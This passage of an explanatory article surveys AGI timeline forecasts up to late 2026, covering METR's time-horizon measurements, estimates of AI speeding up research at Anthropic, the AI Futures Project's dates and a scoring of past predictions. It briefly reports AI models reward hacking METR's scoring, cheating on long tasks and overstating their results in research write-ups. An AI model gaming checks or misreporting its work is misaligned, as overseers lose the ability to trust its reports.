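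The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, asked about methods instead of dates in a 2025 survey. Of those who answered, 76% doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. This result is compatible with early dates, though sceptics often use it against them. Goertzel, for example, shares the doubt but still expects AGI by about 2029. The result also depends on what respondents counted as a current method. They might have regarded a team of AI agents that check one another's proofs as a new method or as an extension of current ones.

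### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

Surveys are good evidence of what informed people believe but weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own respondents, and AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. It also argues that governments have to act on some guess about AI, and that the guesses of thousands of researchers are better than an unexamined one.

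Superforecasters have shown their skill mainly on geopolitical events, which usually resolve within a year or two. A forecaster who is wrong about an election finds out that night and can adjust. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on a forecast of AGI, so the superforecasters' estimate of 2047 may be based more on the experts' published dates than on any special skill.

Panelists may not spend long on each answer. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes his forecasts there as rushed. Pooling answers cancels out individual errors, but not errors that most of the panel shares.

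A wide spread of answers can be more informative than the median. In 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts put it at 81% or more and the least confident quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The most confident quarter did much better. Anyone with access to the individual answers could now check whether those experts also give earlier dates for AGI.

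The panel's members gave their AGI dates by 11 May 2026, four months before the Navier–Stokes proof and six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The AAAI survey and all four AI Impacts surveys are older still. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, researchers brought their date for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years, so the panel's next forecast could be well before 2050. It could also barely change, because the panel's definition of AGI covers every office job, and most office jobs don't involve proving theorems.

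## What measured progress shows at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel last gave dates for AGI in May 2026. There are more recent measurements of AI itself, and some forecasters now base their dates on them. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, introduced in March 2025. It is the length of software task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

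### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

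The AI then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious successes, because a model sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the task's length and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls, the chance of success is:

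*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* reaches 0.8. If *b* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. METR doesn't report the 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

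A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the AI may be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

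### Recent values and doubling times

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks in METR's suite. Since May, METR has warned that the suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

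The speed of the trend depends on the starting year and the set of tasks. METR (2026) compared its original suite with an enlarged one:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a later correction brought the last figure to about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, compared with less than fourfold over the whole record. Extending the 12-hour estimate by 300 days, from February to December 2026, gives about 60 hours on the faster trend and 35 on the slower one. The February estimate is highly uncertain, so both projections are too.

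Cheating also inflates the results for long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take them two. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the problem affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

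### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The people METR times are new to each task, so they are more like freelancers on their first day than employees who already know the project. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

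Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, but two or three times shorter for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. By those estimates, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite could manage about six working weeks of easily checked programming, but only four to six hours of ordinary work at an AI company.

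Ramez Naam (2026) finds a far larger gap than Redwood does in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At the 80% level, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and he thinks the gap is growing. His estimate may differ from Redwood's partly because he used projected horizons, since METR hadn't measured the newest models. But even Redwood's smaller gap means that a horizon on METR's suite overstates what a company can delegate.

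METR tried to close this gap in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago models were clearly below it.

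Training methods help explain this pattern. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A computer can check millions of attempted proofs or programs, but judging whether a research direction was worth choosing is harder and may take months.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Extrapolating any past trend will give dates that are too late if AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 by interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on computing, headcount and unreleased models, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

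The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
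| Models from all developers on the index | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the speed-up isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

A single large advance could also look like a lasting speed-up. Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump, when it introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because only a faster pace keeps adding to the lead over the old trend.

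*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. Progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

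Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR took no payment and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Its estimate therefore deserves more trust than a company's own claim, but less than a study whose data anyone can examine.

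A small experiment gives more direct evidence that newer models speed up research engineering. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot on one easily scored task, and it had no group working without AI.

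### From a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.7

To forecast what AI will do for its own development, the AI Futures Project needs the part of the acceleration that AI causes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at 1.7 times the historical pace. That matches what METR's two figures give if separate causes multiply together:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 from AI

2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else

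1.74 × 1.15 ≈ 2

Adding 80% of the extra speed to the old pace would give 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters much more. Under the original formula, its plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives 1.3.

A factor of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the case in which AI doubles the overall pace:

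1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. If each used to supply half of it, and training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour contributes as its square root, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
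3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the required speed-up may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and other estimates from 2026 were far lower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study from February that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought people who expected AI to help had been less likely to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo himself estimated in August that AI doubled the speed of coding at AI companies. Either AI became much more useful in a few months, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

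### The AI Futures Project's new dates

In August, the group's three forecasters still disagreed widely about Automated Coder, the point when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
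| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They had relied on time horizons until then, but nobody knew how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. So they added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central figures were an uplift of 2 at present, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months:

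log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting 21 months from August 2026 gives May 2028.

METR's report changed the forecasts sharply. In November, everyone in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that is better than a team of the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027. They also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

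| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
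| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which software improvements alone can drive runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most rely on data from one company, and several use the same staff reports or the same estimate by METR. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, more than one of these dates will be too early. But the straight-line forecasts could be too late, because they leave out any further acceleration from automation.

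The restricted model is the hardest to interpret. The group's model simulates many possible futures with different settings, and this forecast keeps only those that matched METR's estimate. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November had a probability of less than 4%. The February date therefore comes from the model's extreme futures, and if the model's structure is wrong, discarding the other futures won't fix it. The group accepts that its model failed and has no firm explanation yet. When the group kept only futures that also had a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

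Someone who trusted the old model could have drawn a different conclusion. Suppose there was a 4% chance that the speed-up was really that large, that METR would report about a doubling 90% of the time if it was, and that it would report the same by mistake 20% of the time if it wasn't. After METR's report, the chance would be:

(0.04 × 0.9) ÷ (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 16%

The group instead concluded that the model's 4% was much too low. That's reasonable if the model left out something important, but it means their new dates depend heavily on METR being right.

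Other forecasters disagree about how surprising the report was. Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas six weeks before the report Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The data for all developers imply 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range, so his forecast may look too low for Anthropic but about right for the industry. Mowshowitz adds that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain sceptical.

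### Where AI research still needs people

Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI could do research that nobody had specified in detail. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

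In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because an AI that writes code and runs experiments can greatly speed up a laboratory even when people still choose the experiments. The failures are harder to reconcile with the February 2027 date for SAR. In the typical future that the restricted model kept, AI already matched the median human researcher's taste in September 2026, but METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

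The Epoch AI and Kirgis studies also have a weakness, because they tested models less capable than Anthropic's internal ones. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the problem. Both already knew of the human method, so their results provide little evidence about whether models can invent such a method themselves. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, before its release. It called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

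Ordinary office work also remains difficult for AI models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. This suggests that a high score on the index does not mean a model can take over a job.

AI is furthest behind people in physical work, as Brooks's estimate for humanoid robots and the limits on Tesla's robotaxis show. Faster AI research could improve the software that controls a robot's hand, but factories would still have to build millions of reliable hands. Robotics therefore matters much more for the surveys' HLMI and FAOL milestones than for most of the optimists' dates, which concern mental or digital work.

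### AI in December 2026 against each definition

The table below applies each optimist's definition of AGI to the AI of December 2026. "Partly met" means that AI clearly does some of what the definition requires, and "untestable" means that the definition specifies no task or leaves the forecaster to decide whether it has been met. If a definition includes "every" or "anything", a single counterexample is enough to show that AI doesn't meet it, so AI could improve greatly in 2027 without changing those verdicts.

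| Forecaster and date | Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2026 or 2027 | Smarter than any human | Untestable | "Smarter" specifies no task |
| Musk, end of 2027 | Superhuman at anything digital | Not met | All six models Hong tested fell short of an employee's standard |
| Musk, 2027 or 2028 | Beats all fields | Not met | Models score philosophical arguments worse than people do |
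| Musk, 2030 or 2031 | Smarter than all of humanity | Untestable | Nobody has an agreed way to add up minds |
| Kurzweil, 2029 | Passes a two-hour Turing test under the rules of his bet | Partly met | AI has passed five-minute tests, but no official session is on record |
| Kurzweil, 2029 | Does anything a human can do | Not met | AI falls short at office work and further short at physical work |
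| Goertzel, 2029 | As generally intelligent as a really smart human on their best day | Partly met | AI proves theorems that defeated the best mathematicians, but does poorly at open-ended research |
| Legg, before 2028 | Does every mental task we ordinarily expect of a person | Not met | Legg still thought it premature to declare AGI in September |
| Hassabis, 2028 or 2029 | Has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Not met | This requires everything in Legg's definition and more |
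| Amodei, 2026 or 2027 | Smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, and able to work alone for days or weeks | Partly met | AI has reached this level in mathematics, but METR doubts that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research |
| Altman, end of 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | Untestable | Altman decides, and outsiders can't see the system |
| Huang, by 2029 | Passes any test people take | Partly met | GPT-6 Astra needed extra software to score above 62.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 |
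| Huang, already here | AGI, undefined | Untestable | Huang gave no definition |
| Son, by 2034 | 10,000 times as intelligent as people | Untestable | Nobody has a unit for such multiples |
| State of AI Report, 2027 | AGI, undefined | Untestable | The prediction has no threshold |

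## How past forecasts have fared

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed without it. In recent years, however, AI has reached many specific goals well before forecasters expected.

### Dates that have expired

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) of Open Philanthropy looked up the best-known early forecasts in their original sources. Several differ from the versions people usually repeat.

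| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What would happen | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 1967 |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest scientific problems | 1978 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 |
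| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine as intelligent as an average person | 1973 to 1978 |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |
| Hans Moravec | 1978 | Human equivalence | Perhaps the 1980s |

Simon, a founder of AI research, made the most famous of these forecasts in a 1960 essay about whether machines would manage companies, though writers often date it to 1965. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon divides work between people and machines by comparative advantage. Under comparative advantage, people keep the jobs where machines outdo them by the least, even if machines are better at everything. Simon expected people to keep some manual work, some unusual problem-solving and services that involve meeting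 customers.

*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) finds that the predictions in Simon's essay hold up remarkably well. That is a fair defence of his employment forecasts. But comparative advantage determines who does a job rather than what machines can do, and in 1980 machines were nowhere near able to do every kind of work a person can. Simon's chess forecast was also wrong, since a computer took 40 years to beat the world champion instead of ten.

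Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives the range in the table. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. No one did, but "more probable than not" can mean a chance only slightly above 50%, so the miss counts less against him than a failed confident prediction would.

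Minsky may never have made the forecast people most often mock him for. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach's article is unreliable in other ways, and gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. However, Minsky did write in 1967 that few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines within a generation, which meant by the 1990s.

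Moravec's supposed date of 2010 is also misleading because it comes from a forecast about hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform ten trillion operations per second, his estimate for a human brain, before 2010. That forecast came true early. Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that Virginia Tech had just passed that speed with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers costing about $6 million. He estimated that the robots of the time had about as much onboard computing power as a guppy's brain.

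He made his failed forecast for AI itself earlier, in the 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He argued that computers fell short of the brain by a factor of a million, that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade". Like Goertzel later, he made his forecast conditional on effort. He had first assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never happened. He also kept raising his estimate of the brain's computing power, from one trillion operations per second in 1974 to ten trillion in 1988 and a hundred trillion in a later book.

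These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Nearly six in ten therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early by any demanding definition of AGI, though the rest could still be right.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

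In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a much larger set of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched literature dating back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the 50% year if the forecaster gave one, and the median answer if a source reported several experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or partial AI, he used that date unchanged. This makes the data rough, because superintelligence should arrive later than human-level AI and partial AI should arrive earlier, though he found about as many forecasts of one as of the other.

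People have often joked that AI is always about twenty years away. In a collection of 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead. A date that close makes a forecaster's work seem important, but it is too far off for anyone to refute during the forecaster's career. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and the time between making the prediction and the date predicted varied among them much as it did among the rest.

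Someone in 2009 could have had sound reasons to expect AGI in 2029, and that forecast would still fall inside the twenty-year cluster. But if people in 1960 and people in 2009 both predict AGI in twenty years, at least one group is wrong, and the twenty-year figure alone gives no reason to trust the later group more.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of that point, about 18% would fall within those five years by chance, so the law has little support. A date thirty years before death would also count against the law, so the test doesn't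 show that people avoid dates within their own lifetimes.

### The mistake about experts

The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the spreadsheet has no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made the error.

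Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession, and AI Impacts published the results in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

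The people closest to AGI give the earliest dates, but the samples are small. The table can't show whether these people know more or are just more hopeful.

Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection and traced 46 of them to three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Futurists who read the same mailing lists may have copied one another's dates, so a cluster of forecasts about twenty years out could partly reflect one community's opinion.

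### Surveys scored task by task

Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to score than forecasts of AGI, because AI systems come to perform some of those tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 survey of AI researchers, noted that respondents expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within ten years, which would allow those forecasts to be tested.

Alexander scored the researchers' forecasts in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found that they had put six milestones too early and six too late. They were exactly right that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019 and to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. But they had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and AI had done neither by 2023.

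The forecasts in the 2022 survey looked much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and none came later. AI had already reached some of them when the researchers answered. They expected AI to become good enough in 2027 to win the World Series of Poker, but Alexander and his fellow judges thought it had reached that level in 2019. Respondents also predicted that five other milestones would take four to ten years, but ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey.

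The count of nine forecasts that proved too late and none that proved too early exaggerates the bias, though. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest date the 2022 respondents gave for any milestone was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early.

Another problem is that the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. That is half the six-year shift expected if the researchers had simply given the same reasonable-sounding wait both times, but the date should not have moved at all if they had been forecasting a fixed event and had learned nothing new.

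### A tournament with fixed deadlines

Questions with a fixed deadline avoid the problem with the 2022 survey, because a forecast can turn out wrong in either direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters for probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by September 2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to results AI later achieved.

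| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. These four results count less against the forecasters than four independent errors would, because all four came from failing to anticipate how rapidly language models would improve.

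The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

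### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared AI progress over the previous 18 months with what several groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only company leaders had overestimated it, and only slightly.

Todd includes his own errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Most other forecasters on the panel gave lower figures than he did.

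Business forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the next equal step is another doubling to 8%, not a rise to 6%. A score of 2% would take 24 years to reach 50% if it rose two points a year, but under five if it doubled every year.

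Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been very good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025; the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also right about RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but they underestimated the score on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, expecting 88% when the best model scored 81%.

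### Mathematics as a test

The largest errors concern mathematics, where AI has moved furthest ahead of expectations.

| Who | When asked | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066 | AI was proving them by 2026 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | The same in 2037 | As above |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | A problem like those of the Millennium Prize in about 2054 | September 2026 |
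| Todd | Undated | A 7% chance of the same by December 2027 | September 2026 |

The researchers asked in December 2024 predicted the event about 28 years too late. It happened less than two years after they were asked. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

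In mathematics, the gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding something new proved small, though Todd had thought it might be wide. His worry was reasonable, because a model can learn standard methods from textbooks, but nobody has written down the method for an unsolved problem.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an event nobody can date. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Because the hypothesis had resisted proof for so long, they thought a solution probably wasn't close. Anthropic found a proof with its Claude model in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala were right that such events are hard to date, but that means they can come early as well as late, though people often take it as a reason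 to expect a long wait.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* was one of the most aggressive scenarios when it came out, and events have moved more slowly than it predicted. The AI Futures Project graded its own measurable predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario had an AI company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

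The results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had AI going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. The lower figure uses the graph that the group originally published, which contained an error.

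In February 2026 the group put the overall pace at about 65%. Its preliminary analysis in July, using more data, raised that to about 75%. The averaging method matters just as much, because weighting every prediction equally in February would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence comes 21 to 33 months after publication. At 75% of that pace:

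21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months, or August 2027

33 ÷ 0.75 = 44 months, or December 2028

This assumes that the pace stays constant. In February, using the 65% figure, the group expected that slower growth in computing power and staff would push the period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though progress has been slower than it predicted. Most other forecasts predicted slower progress than has occurred. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, however, projecting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

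### Why AGI dates ran early and task dates ran late

Part of the contrast comes from when the forecasts are scored. If AGI hasn't arrived, every date for it that has passed was too early, and nobody can yet say that 2060 or 2150 is too late. For a task that AI has already done, any date still in the future was too late. Anyone who scores only the forecasts that can be scored today will therefore find that the dates for AGI were too early and those for mathematics too late, whatever the forecasters' real bias.

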